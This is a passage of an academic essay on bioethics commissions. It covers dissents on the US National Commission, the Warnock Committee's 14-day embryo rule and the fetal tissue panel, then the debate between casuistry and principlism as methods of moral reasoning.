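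The members who voted yes did not agree on a single argument either. The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects printed its own account of its reasoning and a longer one signed by six members, including a priest, a Protestant theologian and two scientists. Both accounts use the same three principles, so the six were not divided from the rest in the way Toulmin's Catholics and humanists were. Louisell signed the longer account and added a short statement comparing such research on children, if it could ever be justified, to drafting young people for national defense. He hoped that the "alternative ethical rationalizations" would not cause confusion.

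Looking back in 2006, Beauchamp agreed with the dissenters that the majority had relied heavily on public benefit, though he denied that this was its only commitment. He said he wrote most of the Belmont Report with the debate over children in mind, and that it set respect for persons and justice beside beneficence partly to keep public benefit from overriding them. The dissenters lost on the rule, which is still in force, but their worry about utility is reflected in the Belmont Report, the Commission's best-known document.

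### The Warnock Committee

According to *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?*, an American body, the Ethics Advisory Board, first proposed stopping embryo research at 14 days after fertilization in 1979. The British committee that Mary Warnock chaired from 1982 to 1984 made the limit well known. The primitive streak, which marks the start of the body's layout, appears around the fifteenth day, and after that the embryo can no longer become twins.

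Warnock's committee had 16 members and attached three dissents to *The Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*. Three members opposed all research on human embryos. Four others accepted research on embryos left over from fertility treatment but opposed creating embryos for research. Two members, including one of those four, wanted surrogacy allowed under license.

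Thirteen members accepted some embryo research, but four of them joined the three who opposed all of it in opposing the creation of embryos for research. The majority on that point was only 9 to 7.

Benjamin uses the 14-day limit as his example of a compromise, and Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, also describes the committee as seeking one. But Warnock, who chaired the committee, wrote in *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (1985) that there was no halfway point between controlled research and none, so the committee recommended what most of its members thought right. All the members, including the three who opposed research, agreed that Britain needed a regulator.

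The three dissenters argued that the law must protect an embryo as it protects actual people because an embryo is a potential person. Warnock answered that an egg is also a potential person, given the right conditions, and that it was not obvious to her that there is always a duty to supply them. Defenders of the argument reply that researchers deliberately create these embryos and then destroy them. Warnock thought this made the wrong depend on the researchers' motive, which was to improve human life, but neither side could persuade the other.

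Nobody disputed that the embryo was alive and human, so more science would not have helped. A test like Lebacqz's did not work here either. Warnock wrote that if pain were the only thing that mattered, a scientist could keep an embryo alive for weeks under anesthetic, which no one would tolerate. She admitted that the 14-day limit was "intuitive" and perhaps "sentimental", but she did not think morality could do without sentiment.

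A Church of England board split over the same question, partly because its members disagreed about how to act when in doubt. Norman Fowler, the minister who had set up the Warnock committee, read from the board's report in a House of Commons debate (Hansard, 1984). Some members held that as long as there is doubt about the embryo, people should take the safer course and protect it from the beginning. The majority held that people may act on the more probable view, which they took to be that an embryo under 14 days old is not yet entitled to the same protection. Two people could disagree about this even if they agreed on how likely it is that an early embryo matters.

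In February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell to ban experiments on embryos, but it never became law. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990 followed the committee's majority instead. It allowed licensed research for up to 14 days and let scientists create embryos for research. According to Hansard, the Labour member Frank Field tried to amend the legislation because he feared "embryo farms". Hammond-Browning attributes Parliament's reversal to a united scientific community and increasingly divided religious opponents.

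In 2016 two teams grew embryos in the laboratory for close to 14 days and stopped because of the rule, as *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* recounts. Some scientists now want a longer limit. The dissenters did not anticipate this pressure in any of their three statements.

### The fetal tissue panel

In 1988 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked a panel of 21 people whether the government should fund research on transplanting tissue from aborted fetuses into patients to treat diseases such as Parkinson's. The government had suspended funding while it waited for an answer. Three members, Ryan, Patricia King and Dorothy Height, had served on the National Commission.

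A large majority found the research acceptable as public policy, provided the decision to have an abortion stayed separate from the decision to donate. Doctors were to raise donation only after the woman had decided on an abortion. Nobody could pay her for the tissue, and she could not choose who received it. These conditions allowed members to accept the research without agreeing about abortion. Defenders of the research compared it to transplanting organs from a murder victim, which does not make the surgeon a party to the murder.

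James Bopp, a lawyer for the anti-abortion movement, and James Burtchaell, a Catholic theologian, wrote the main dissent. They argued that researchers who rely on a steady supply of tissue from abortions become complicit in those abortions. They also predicted that some undecided women would choose abortion because they could tell themselves that good would come of it. Their complicity argument is incompatible with the majority's reasoning, but evidence could in principle test their prediction.

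The dissenters won at first, when the Department of Health and Human Services extended the suspension indefinitely in 1989. The department argued, much as they had, that funding would encourage abortions. President Clinton lifted the suspension in 1993, and Congress wrote safeguards like those the panel had recommended into law that year. The Trump administration restricted the research again in 2019, and the Biden administration reversed most of those restrictions in 2021.

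### Publishing dissents or speaking with one voice

Warnock suspected that ministers had hoped her committee would give them a single clear answer. She thought the committee was right not to, because the country was divided and a unanimous committee would not have represented it. She also recognized that this makes legislating difficult, since a law, unlike moral opinion, has to be definite and apply to everyone.

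There is little sign in these cases that publishing dissents weakens a commission's authority, which is the usual argument against it. The Department adopted the fetal recommendations almost unchanged within weeks, although Louisell and Lebacqz had both published their disagreements, but it shelved most of the psychosurgery report, which had only one dissenter. Officials who disliked the fetal tissue panel's conclusion found the minority's arguments useful, but they would probably have found similar arguments elsewhere. The cases are few, and officials had political reasons of their own in each.

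Dissents are also useful as a record. Hammond-Browning found in 2014 that the House of Commons Library had misplaced most of the written evidence that organizations sent to the Warnock committee. The committee had never published this evidence or explained how much weight it gave each submission. Without the dissents, it would be much harder to learn which objections the committee's own members took seriously.

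The stronger argument for a commission speaking with one voice is that other people must apply its rules, and they need an agreed reason as well as a verdict. Suppose a review board must decide whether taking a bone marrow sample is a "minor" increase in risk for a child with leukemia. If the rule rests on parents' authority to let their children ski, the board might compare the sample's risk with that of skiing. If it rests on what is normal for this child, the board might compare the sample with her earlier treatment, and the rule would then allow more risk for a child who has had a hard year of treatment.

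## Did the Commission reason from cases or from principles?

Review boards can only learn the reason behind a rule if the people who wrote the rule had one in common. Toulmin thought the members of the National Commission mostly did not. He and Jonsen, who had been one of the eleven, later turned his observation into an argument and published it in a 1988 book defending casuistry. It runs roughly like this:

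1. The members nearly always agreed on what to recommend.
2. When they explained why, they appealed to different principles.
3. They were surer of the recommendations than of the principles.
4. So the principles were not what supported the recommendations.

Toulmin had already said most of this in his 1982 lecture, but his book with Jonsen went further. Jonsen and Toulmin wrote that the Commission's members were not committed to any common set of principles, and that their certainty came instead from a shared sense of what was at stake in particular kinds of situations (quoted in Reichlin 2026, *Etica dei principi*).

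Beauchamp disagreed. He described the three Belmont principles as the framework the Commission had worked with, and he thought casuists relied on principles even when they denied it.

The votes only partly support the claim of near-agreement, since the members were closest on the easier questions and settled several hard ones by majority or bargain. The claim that they gave different justifications does not fit well with what they signed. For example, the majority's two accounts of research with children used the same three principles. Knowing where those principles came from helps show how much they meant to the members.

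### How the members settled on three principles

When Congress asked for basic ethical principles, the members could have pointed to the Nuremberg Code, the rules on human experiments that American judges issued in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors. In *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, a 1998 talk to a later federal bioethics commission, Jonsen recalled that the members were sure Congress wanted more. They asked five ethicists for essays on what an ethical principle is and how to use one. They also read the philosopher Hans Jonas and the theologian Paul Ramsey, who both put the subject's consent first and denied that benefit to society could justify using people without it.

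In February 1976 the members spent four days at Belmont House in Elkridge, Maryland. On the first night Toulmin summed up the essays and said the central question was how to reconcile the protection of individual rights with "the fruitful pursuit of the collective enterprise". By the end of the meeting the members had a list of three principles. Beauchamp, who had not yet joined the staff, later heard that they had started with as many as seven.

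When Beauchamp did join, the staff director, Michael Yesley, assigned him to write the report. Beauchamp asked what the three principles meant. In *Tom Beauchamp*, a 2004 oral history from the Department of Health and Human Services, he recalled Yesley replying that he was not sure, that he was not sure the Commission knew either, and that it was Beauchamp's job to find out.

Beauchamp said there was "complete agreement on these three words", but the members disagreed about what the words meant and how the principles were related. They talked several times about revising the list. The agreement lasted partly because Ryan, the chairman, insisted on leaving the list alone, since changing it would start a whole new discussion.

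The members thought Beauchamp's drafts of the Belmont Report were too philosophical. They wanted something review board members would read, and they had him take out the references to Kant and Mill. He estimated that their discussions of the report in session fill fewer than 100 pages of transcript, though drafting took about two years. He thought he had been given the assignment because he was new and nobody else wanted it.

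The finished report has three parts. The first, by the physician Robert Levine, distinguishes research from ordinary medical practice. The second sets out the principles, and the third gives each principle one main practical use. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice requires selecting subjects fairly.

Suppose researchers want to test a new sleeping pill in a nursing home. Respect for persons means asking each resident for consent, and taking extra care with those whose dementia makes it hard to decide. Beneficence means comparing the risk of falls at night with what doctors could learn from the trial. Justice means asking why the researchers chose a nursing home, when younger people who live at home also take sleeping pills. If they chose it because the residents are easy to find and unlikely to complain, that is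 a reason not to go ahead.

The members did not rank the three principles, so the Belmont Report does not tell a review board what to do when two of them conflict. Beauchamp and Jonsen both thought respect for persons mattered most in practice. Beauchamp called it a kind of threshold, since researchers cannot go ahead without valid consent from the subject or from someone entitled to give it on the subject's behalf. He thought justice came a distant third.

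Jonsen compared the three principles to the Bill of Rights, which does not rank rights either. When two rights conflict, a court decides by looking at the circumstances of the case. The example he gave OHRP was the near impasse over research on healthy children, which he illustrated with polio prevention. He said such research seemed to go against all the Commission's principles, but the members thought no one could judge it without knowing how urgent the need was and how likely the harm.

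This is good evidence that the principles left many verdicts open, but it does not show that the members lacked common principles. By February 1976 they had agreed on three principles, at least as headings. In 1998 Jonsen called these "the right ones, necessary and sufficient" for research ethics, which is hard to reconcile with what he and Toulmin had written ten years earlier. He also said that the members had believed as principlists, who work from several middle-level principles, but worked as casuists.

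It is unclear how reliable these memories are. Jonsen told OHRP that the last edit of the Belmont Report took place at his home in San Francisco, with him at the typewriter and Yesley, Toulmin and fellow commissioners Brady and Lebacqz present. Beauchamp told HHS in the same year that he, Toulmin and Jonsen had done it in a day in a meeting room at the National Institutes of Health. Perhaps there were two sessions, and each man remembered a different one as the last.

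Jonsen and Beauchamp also disagreed about who wrote the other reports. Jonsen said the commissioners wrote them, which he thought rare for a federal panel. Beauchamp remembered the staff, especially Barbara Mishkin, doing much of the drafting. Jonsen said in 1998 that when the members wrote the Belmont Report they had not thought about epidemics, although Turtle had raised the subject in his dissent.

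None of these slips matters much by itself. But Toulmin was recalling how the members reasoned, which is much harder to remember accurately than where a meeting took place. Anything the members wrote or said at the time deserves more weight than his recollections.

### Principles in the fetal report

The members chose the three Belmont principles at the retreat in February 1976, and only the fetal report came before it. This weakens one argument for Toulmin's view, that the members can hardly have deduced their earlier recommendations from principles they wrote last. In the prisoners report, which came out later in 1976, they argued openly from respect and justice, and admitted that respect was a reason both to protect prisoners and to let them choose.

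The fetal report does not support the chronological argument either. In the text that Louisell reprinted, the members listed general principles for research on human subjects before they gave their recommendations. Researchers should avoid or at least minimize harm, treat people fairly without discriminating between classes, and respect subjects' integrity by requiring informed consent. These principles, listed nine months before the retreat, are close to the three Belmont principles. The members added a fourth for fetal research, respect for the human character of the fetus.

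A committee can reach its conclusions first and add the principles afterwards. The members said their statement of principles was limited because Congress had made them report on fetuses before they could study the topic properly. They also worked the way Toulmin described. After listing the principles, they sorted the research into types and considered each type in turn. They separated research meant to help the subject from research that was not, and research directed at the woman from research directed at the fetus. They also sorted it by whether the woman planned an abortion, whether the research came before, during or after the abortion, and whether the fetus could survive outside the womb.

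The Commission used a principle and a comparison together when it considered the fetus that could not survive. It classed the fetus as a dying subject, and it thought respect for the dying ruled out research that would alter how long the fetus lived. It used the comparison with dying patients to work out what respect required, but the comparison would have had no moral force without some idea that the dying are owed respect.

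The members' disagreement about abortion is the clearest exception to Toulmin's pattern. They recorded "basic agreement" on what they called the equality principle, equal protection for the two kinds of fetus, but disagreement about how it applied to the drug that crosses the placenta. If Toulmin's account held here, they would have agreed about the drug and disagreed about the principle.

The members were similarly split over whether a woman could let researchers change the timing or method of her abortion. Some wanted the research to have no influence on the abortion. Others would allow changes that added no risk, and still others would allow riskier ones if she understood the risk and the abortion took place by the twentieth week. The members agreed on informed consent as a principle but disagreed about how much it could justify.

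Toulmin could reply that the members agreed only on the words "equal protection", which stood for two different principles. Equal protection might mean that researchers may do the same things to both fetuses, or that they may expose both to the same chance of injury. These amount to much the same thing for a fetus going to term, but they differ for a fetus due for abortion within two weeks, and there the members disagreed.

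This is partly right, but it is not enough to support the claim that the members were surer of their verdicts than of their principles. Neither reading of the principle gave them a verdict on the drug that they could all accept, and they sent such studies to a national review body. They may well have been surer of the verdict than of any principle on consent procedures for five-year-olds, Toulmin's own example, but they were surer of the principles on the drug and on Jonsen's polio case.

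### An afternoon in March 1976

On March 12, 1976, a month after the retreat, the members met in Bethesda, Maryland, to begin deciding what to recommend about prisoners. Ryan described two extreme positions. One was that prisons are so coercive that no research should take place in them. The other was that prisoners have rights, including the right to volunteer.

Cooke moved that the Commission should not categorically exclude any class of people, including prisoners, from biomedical research. The members could not agree on what the motion meant. Lebacqz pointed out that Turtle, who had been leaning toward excluding prisoners on principle, was absent. Jonsen asked whether anyone would argue that prisoners were unfit to volunteer simply because they were prisoners, and nobody did. Toulmin called the motion unclear and said a vote on it would not clarify anything.

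King wanted to go back to a principle instead. She read out a paragraph, which she called "a gem", from a paper on ethics that Toulmin and others had prepared. According to the paragraph, taking part in research can be a benefit or a burden. Where it is a benefit, researchers should not systematically exclude particular groups, and where it is a burden, they should not systematically pick them to carry it.

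Toulmin, who said he distrusted phrases like "in principle" and "a priori", tried to separate the general question from the narrower one of whether a prison sentence, which stops a man from taking foreign holidays, should also stop him from volunteering for research. He thought this was a question about punishment that no general principle of ethics would answer. Seldin wanted to judge prisons by their actual conditions, since they ranged from concentration camps to, perhaps, enlightened institutions. King said she could not decide about a ban until she had heard what conditions the Commission would impose. Lebacqz finally asked Cooke to withdraw the motion so that they could move on, and the seconder withdrew.

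So far the afternoon had gone much as Toulmin would have predicted. The members had spent a long time discussing an abstract statement that none of them much disagreed with, and had made no progress.

Lebacqz then suggested starting from an essay that the philosopher Cornel West had written for the Commission. West asked what rules free and rational people would choose under fair conditions. He concluded that valid consent requires a person to know what the research involves, to agree openly, and to decide on rational grounds in conditions of equality and fairness. He thought prisoners could meet every requirement except equality and fairness, at least in prisons as they were.

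West also distinguished coercion, which threatens to make someone's life worse, from bribery, which offers to make it better. Research in prisons offered money and better living conditions, so by his definition it did not coerce anyone. Lebacqz found the distinction helpful because it moved the question from whether a prisoner could consent to whether the offer was fair.

Louisell, a law professor, answered with a case. If the police beat a suspect until he confesses, they have coerced him. If they promise a lighter sentence for an immediate confession, West's distinction would make it a bribe, but people regard that as coercion too. Ryan replied that a mother who promises her child a favor for doing something good is also offering a bribe, and a socially acceptable one.

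Ryan thought a prisoner could freely choose to take part in research if it was one of many worthwhile things he could do, but that the offer was much more troubling if research was his only way to earn money or his only relief from miserable conditions. Louisell agreed, but reminded him of the prison at Jackson, where the drug companies' attractive clinics stood next to harsh cells and a prisoner might volunteer in the hope of decent medical care.

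Both concerns reappear in the conditions the members later published, which required other work at comparable pay and good medical care for prisoners in general. This does not prove that the exchange produced those conditions, but Toulmin's account would lead one to look for this kind of route from argument to recommendation. The members started with a requirement of fairness, tested a definition against cases they all judged the same way, and ended up with a better idea of what would make an offer unfair.

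The commissioners argued about West's requirements but did not discuss the theory behind them. His idea of asking what free people would choose under fair conditions closely resembles Rawls's theory of justice, and a utilitarian or a natural law theorist would have had reason to object to it, but none of the commissioners did.

Some of the disagreement that afternoon was about facts. An interview study in several prisons had found that 95 percent of subjects thought their participation was purely voluntary, and that about 70 percent gave money as a reason for taking part. Prisoners who took part were also more likely to have paid jobs in the prison. Cooke concluded that the volunteers were the men with the most freedom to say no. Lebacqz replied that they might be the most desperate for money, perhaps because they had families to support. To settle that, the members needed to know more about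 the prisoners' finances, which they could not learn from the principles or from a comparison with other cases.

### Shared principles without a shared theory

Even if the members were surer of many recommendations than of any principle, the principles could still have supported the recommendations. Beauchamp describes a method from Rawls called reflective equilibrium, in which people begin with the judgments they are most confident of, look for principles that fit them, and then adjust both until they are consistent. A principle that explains many judgments can add support to each of them, even if people were initially surer of the judgments than of the principle.

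Beauchamp, in *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics* (1994), also argued that cases alone cannot produce verdicts. If one person will die without another's bone marrow, he wrote, no further facts will show that the second person ought to donate unless we add some norm, such as that people ought to help others survive in this way.

The dispute over sick children is a good test of his argument. The majority and Turtle knew the same facts about sick children and their healthy siblings. Comparing the children more closely would not have ended the disagreement, because the members needed a view about which differences matter. A casuist can say that people learn such views from other cases, and that may be true, but members who relied on such a view were no longer reasoning from cases alone.

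Toulmin's argument is much stronger against moral theories. He held that the members' religious or humanist principles served only to fit the shared conclusions to each member's other beliefs, and little that the members published contradicts this. A theologian and a physiologist could sign the same account of research on children without agreeing on whether morality comes from God.

Beauchamp did not really disagree. He drew his principles from what he called the common morality, the moral norms that all reasonable people share, and wrote that people agree far more on these than on the general norms in philosophers' theories. In the last edition of their textbook (2019), he and James Childress accepted that people are often more confident about particular cases than about moral theories, as Reichlin notes. They still held that the central principles of common morality are the most certain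 of all. Reichlin thinks they had absorbed much of the casuists' criticism by then, and that Jonsen had come to accept a moderate use of principles.

Both sides were largely right, because the members shared middle-level principles but not a theory. Jonsen and Toulmin went too far in 1988 when they wrote that the members had no common set of principles, though the mistake is easier to understand if by "principles" they meant something like the axioms of a theory.

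This settlement is not quite convincing, however, because the shared principles were vague. Beauchamp himself thought the members had made respect for persons into a "mishmash" by mixing in considerations of beneficence. He argued at the time for keeping the two apart, but lost. The members agreed on the names of three principles and then appointed someone to work out what they meant, so they had not agreed on very much. Such vague principles cannot explain why the members converged on particular rules, since both the majority and the dissenters on research on children could use them.

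The principles could limit the arguments that members were willing to rely on. Jonsen thought the most important thing about the Belmont Report was its rejection of what he called crass social utilitarianism, the view that benefit to society is enough to justify using people. Beauchamp had the same aim in writing it. Without these principles, Cooke's charge that the majority had relied on utility alone would have been only a description of the majority's reasoning, not a serious criticism.

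A principle can also apply to cases its writers did not have in mind. Most of the famous cases in 1976 were scandals in which researchers had used people who could not easily refuse. Anyone reasoning only by comparison with those cases would mainly have learned to keep vulnerable people out of research. In the 1980s, many people with AIDS demanded to join trials because that was their only chance of getting an experimental drug. Beauchamp recalled in 2004 that the Commission had always thought of taking part in research as a burden. But the paragraph King read out in March 1976 covered both the mistake of burdening a group with research and the mistake of excluding a group from it.

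## Casuistry and the reply from principles

In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin told the history of casuistry and argued that sensible people still reason by comparing cases. If they were right, people with different moral theories share a method, and their agreement on cases need not come from luck or bargaining.

Jonsen and Toulmin contrasted two ways of arguing about ethics. One, like geometry, starts with a universal rule, adds the facts and deduces an answer as certain as the rule. The other resembles a doctor's diagnosis. The doctor compares her patient with typical cases of the diseases she knows, decides which fits best, and changes her mind if a new symptom appears.

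Casuistry, as they defined it, is much more like the diagnosis. A casuist starts from a *paradigm case*, whose verdict is clear to nearly everyone, and reasons by analogy to an opinion about whether someone has a particular obligation and how strict it is. *Casuistry as bioethical method* (Braunack-Mayer, 2001) quotes their definition, which describes the resulting rules as "general but not universal or invariable" because they hold for certain only in typical conditions.

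Casuistry flourished between about 1556 and 1656, according to *Notes on Moral Theology* (Spohn 1993). Trade, exploration and religious conflict had raised questions that the inherited rules did not answer, such as whether a priest in Protestant England could lie about who he was. Priests hearing confessions also needed to judge how far people's circumstances excused them, and one Jesuit leader recommended that confessors study cases for an hour a day (Keenan 1996, *The Return of Casuistry*). Many casuists came to accept that a person could follow any opinion with respectable support, even if the arguments against it were better. In his *Provincial Letters*, which he began publishing in 1656, the French mathematician and religious writer Blaise Pascal ridiculed the excuses this allowed, and "casuistry" has been an insult ever since. Jonsen and Toulmin thought the trouble lay in abuses of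 the method. Gaffney (1990), in a review called *Principles, First or Last?*, found them inconsistent about Pascal, because they first allowed that he might have attacked only bad casuistry, then wrote that he had rejected all of it.

### How a casuist works through a case

The old casuists left no description of their method, so Jonsen and Toulmin inferred one from the cases. Jonsen later set out the steps in several articles, not always in the same order. They run roughly as follows:

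1. Sort cases into types, such as lies told to protect someone.
2. Find a paradigm case of the type, one where the facts are clear and it is very hard to argue for the opposite verdict.
3. Identify the maxims that bear on the new case, which are short working rules such as "persons have a right to take their own risks". Then list its circumstances: who, what, when, where, why, how and by what means.
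4. Compare the new case with the paradigm, and change the circumstances to see which of them affect the verdict.
5. State how firm the conclusion is.

The theologian John Mair and his colleagues at the University of Paris used this kind of analogy when merchants wanted them to permit maritime insurance. For centuries people had read a papal ruling from the 1230s as forbidding it. The theologians compared an insurer, who guarantees the value of a cargo, with a ship's captain, who undertakes to bring the cargo to port. Everyone already accepted the captain's role, and the theologians found no relevant difference between the two, so they concluded that insurance was not usury.

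Research on healthy children shows all five steps. Suppose researchers want to know the normal iron levels in six-year-olds. They ask to take one teaspoon of blood from the arm of each of 200 healthy children, none of whom will benefit.

The type of case here is nontherapeutic research on healthy children. Cases range from a clearly acceptable study, in which researchers only weigh and measure the children, to a clearly unacceptable one, in which doctors sedate them and take a piece of liver with a needle just to have normal tissue for comparison. Several maxims apply: parents may let a child do a small favor for other people, nobody should injure a child to help a stranger, and an adult should listen when a frightened child says no.

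| Circumstance | Weighing and measuring | One teaspoon of blood | Liver biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the child feels | Nothing unpleasant | A sharp pinch | Soreness after the sedation wears off |
| What could go wrong | Almost nothing | A bruise or a faint | Internal bleeding, rarely serious |
| Known from ordinary checkups | Yes | Often | No |
| Child can stop partway | Yes | Yes | No |

The blood draw is more like the weighing than the biopsy, so it may go ahead if the parents agree and the child does not object. A casuist would call this conclusion fairly firm. It is less firm than the verdict on weighing, because needles hurt and some children dread them.

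The casuist then changes the circumstances. If a child cries and pulls her arm away, the researchers should stop, and that conclusion is very firm. If they want a sample every hour for twelve hours, through a tube left in the arm, the child loses about 4 percent of her blood and spends a day in a hospital bed. No ordinary checkup is like that, and reasonable people could disagree about whether to allow it. If the children live in an orphanage whose director signs the forms, the procedure is the same, but the study begins to resemble Willowbrook.

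Some cases end without a verdict. Keenan's example is Simon, a healthy 29-year-old with HIV who applies to join a Catholic religious order. Orders routinely examine candidates' health because they need members who can work. Simon's case has something in common with those examinations, but also with the case of a poor school district, whose head should not test applicants for teaching jobs in order to turn away those who might become expensive.

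Keenan concluded that the order could not reject Simon because of his test result alone. To go further, its admissions committee had to find out when he was infected, how the infection had progressed, how long his training would take and whether the order could afford to care for him. Effective combination treatment for HIV became available at about the time Keenan was writing and would have changed several of the answers, which is one reason to treat such a conclusion as provisional.

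### Do cases need principles to connect them?

The table compares pain, danger and familiarity because someone judged that those features matter. A person who thinks it wrong to use a child for other people's benefit, however gently, would add a row asking whether the procedure is for the child's own good. The answer is no in all three columns, so weighing the child then looks like a milder form of the same wrong as the biopsy. Paul Ramsey, whom the Commission's members had read, thought roughly this about research that does not benefit the child.

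Arras's general objection in *Principles and Particularity* (1994) was that a casuist needs norms about which similarities matter, whether or not she states them, to decide that a case belongs with one paradigm rather than another. Arras mocked the idea that people could simply see where a case belongs by "immaculate perception". Beauchamp added that a norm connecting two cases cannot be one of the facts of either case.

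In *Are Principles Ever Properly Ignored?* (1994), a reply to Beauchamp, Hanson argued that he separated facts from values too sharply. Calling a patient's condition "degraded" both describes and judges it. The fact that someone has promised to do something already gives him a reason to do it, without a further premise that people ought to keep promises.

Hanson also discussed Beauchamp's example of a person who will die without someone else's bone marrow. Beauchamp completed the argument with the norm that everyone ought to donate in such cases, which Hanson thought almost certainly false. She would rather know more about the two people, including their ages, health and how they are related.

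She was right that many ordinary descriptions contain judgments. But "promise" and "degraded" are general words that people learn to use across many cases, so a casuist who relies on them still relies on something general. Principlists have a similar difficulty. A committee that accepts the principle of doing no harm must still decide whether a pinprick counts as harm. If every such decision required another principle, the committee would never finish. With either method, people eventually have to recognize what a case is an example of.

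Beauchamp also suspected that maxims were principles under another name. Jonsen had written that the work of casuistry is to determine which maxim should rule a case, and to what extent. Beauchamp replied that this was exactly what principlists do. Keenan answered that maxims are only rules of thumb, which casuists find in the paradigm cases and do not use to deduce anything. That is hard to reconcile with Jonsen's later account, in which a maxim is a principle narrowed to fit a particular case.

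The strictest casuists, among whom Arras counted Toulmin, say that principles merely summarize verdicts people have already reached. Arras thought this did not follow even if people learn principles from cases. Doctors may have learned the value of confidentiality from particular cases, but it still gives them a reason to keep the next patient's secret, so a summary of good judgments can guide new ones. This objection succeeds against a casuist who claims to use no general norms, but it has little force against one who uses and revises them.

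### Biased paradigms and missing traditions

Casuists begin with what people agree on, but a community can agree on something unjust. The philosophers Loretta Kopelman and Tom Tomlinson both made this objection to the new casuistry in the 1990s. Beauchamp thought casuists had no clear way to keep a line of cases from going wrong if it began with a poor analogy. The merchants had asked for the ruling Mair gave on insurance, though it was probably right.

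The choice of a paradigm case can strongly influence the verdict on a new one. Arras illustrated the casuists' method with a study of nursing-home residents who have Alzheimer's disease and refuse to eat. He compared it with the Nazi doctors' freezing experiments on prisoners. The study involves filming residents at meals, with their families' agreement and a committee's supervision. It differs so much from the Nazi experiments that it might be acceptable without the residents' own consent.

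But almost any study looks acceptable beside those experiments. The cancer-cell injections at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital make a closer comparison, because those patients, like the residents, were frail and living in an institution. With that case in mind, a committee would ask harder questions about what the residents understand and whether any of them could object. A study's great difference from a clearly wrong case is only weak evidence that it is right, so casuists also need a similar case that is clearly acceptable.

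Bias can also enter when someone writes up the case. Arras complained that early bioethics cases were short and that professionals usually defined the problem. His example was a hospital patient with drug-resistant tuberculosis who kept leaving his room. The doctors presented the question as whether to lock him in, and did not say why he kept going out. Casuists can reply that they want longer, more detailed cases. Keenan adds that today's casuists choose their cases in public, where others can challenge the choice, while the old casuists decided matters among themselves.

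Hanson's strongest argument was that principles do not escape the problem. Beauchamp had said his principles came from common morality and the traditions of medicine. The doctors in the Tuskegee study misled sick men for forty years, although their profession had taught its members for centuries to avoid harming patients. She also pointed to major studies of heart disease that used only men. When she gave her paper, a physician in the audience told her that excluding women had nothing to do with ethics, because they might become pregnant and ruin a study.

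Her examples show that people can hold a good principle and fail to apply it. A principle may still have one advantage over a stock of approved cases. People whom a community has mistreated can appeal to its own principle, asking, for example, why "do no harm" did not apply to the men at Tuskegee. A casuist can make the same complaint by analogy, but only if the community has already settled a similar enough case.

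Kevin Wildes, a Jesuit philosopher, objected that the old casuists had a church, with shared teaching and an authority to settle disputes, and that modern bioethics has nothing like it. *Can phronesis save the life of medical ethics?* makes the related argument that *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, requires a view of the goods at stake in a case. If people disagree about those goods, looking closely at cases is unlikely to produce consensus.

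The National Commission's record gives this objection some support. Its members came from different traditions but all condemned certain scandals, and comparing cases helped them extend that agreement. They had no such shared case for research before an abortion, because what one member saw as a dying subject in need of protection, another might see differently. They split over the drug that crosses the placenta.

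Still, the shared background need not be religious. Jonsen thought modern bioethics had its own paradigm cases, such as that of Karen Ann Quinlan, a young woman in a coma-like state. In 1976 her father won the right in a New Jersey court to have her taken off a respirator. Years of public argument gave people with different beliefs a common point of comparison.

Braunack-Mayer's interviews suggest that much depends on that public argument. In 1993 she asked 15 family doctors in South Australia about ethical problems in their work. The 13 usable recordings contained 84 stories. One doctor remembered a fellow medical student who had caught tuberculosis. The laboratory told the ward staff before anyone told the student, who then lost a year of his training. The doctor concluded that confidentiality matters.

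The doctors moved from case to case and adjusted their rules as they went, much as Jonsen and Toulmin had described. But most of their stories were private. The doctors had not chosen them for their clear verdicts, and few other people had debated them, so the stories could not serve as paradigm cases for anyone else. Braunack-Mayer concluded that ordinary moral reasoning is only partly casuistic. Her sample was small and the doctors were volunteers, so it cannot show how common the pattern is, but it suggests that telling stories about cases is easier than building a shared stock of cases.

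Gaffney raised a different limit. Some questions, such as how a country should pay for medical care, are too large to compare with one another. He thought people had to decide these with broad principles, which they might have learned from cases. Mair's argument worked because an insurer and a captain do similar things on a similar scale.

### The four principles

Beauchamp and the religious ethicist Childress began teaching ethical theory together in 1975, in a short course at Georgetown University for doctors, nurses, scientists and others. Beauchamp leaned toward judging acts by their consequences, while Childress thought some duties did not depend on consequences. They recalled in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics: Marking Its Fortieth Anniversary* that they soon noticed their two approaches could support the same principles. Their book, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, first appeared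 in 1979, the same year as the Belmont Report.

Beauchamp and Childress agreed on the principles and disagreed only about the theory behind them, which is nearly the reverse of what Toulmin reported. They also seldom disagreed about particular conclusions. The hardest question for them was whether it is ever right to overrule a competent person's choice for that person's own good.

Their book has four principles:

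- respect for autonomy, which means respecting people's capacity to make their own decisions;
- nonmaleficence, which means not causing harm;
- beneficence, which means providing benefits and weighing them against risks and costs;
- justice, which means distributing benefits, risks and costs fairly.

The Belmont Report's three principles cover the same obligations as Beauchamp and Childress's four, since the report's principle of beneficence includes avoiding harm. Beauchamp and Childress did not rank their principles. Each one states a real obligation, which a person may set aside only when another obligation outweighs it in the circumstances. Philosophers call such obligations *prima facie*. For example, it is right to break a promise to save a life, but the promise was still an obligation, and the person who broke it may owe an apology.

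The philosophers K. Danner Clouser and Bernard Gert attacked this approach in 1990 and called it "principlism". They said the principles were little more than a checklist of headings for thinking about a problem, with no theory to tie them together and nothing to determine which should take priority when two conflicted.

The blood draw shows what they meant. Respect for autonomy raises the question of who can decide for a six-year-old. A committee would note under nonmaleficence that the needle hurts, and under beneficence that other children may be helped. Justice raises the question of which children the researchers plan to approach. These points matter, but a committee could consider all four and still have no answer. Arras saw many people recite what each principle seemed to require, even where the requirements conflicted, and then announce a conclusion.

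Beauchamp accepted that principles help sort and label problems, but thought they also guide conduct, often on their own when no obligations conflict. He pointed out that his book had called for more specific rules since 1979. Clouser and Gert wanted a single unified theory that would remove conflicts between obligations. Beauchamp did not believe in one, and argued that no system of rules could anticipate every conflict. Arras asked in a footnote why Clouser and Gert, if they had a way to weigh principles, had not shared it with Beauchamp and Childress.

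### Balancing and specification

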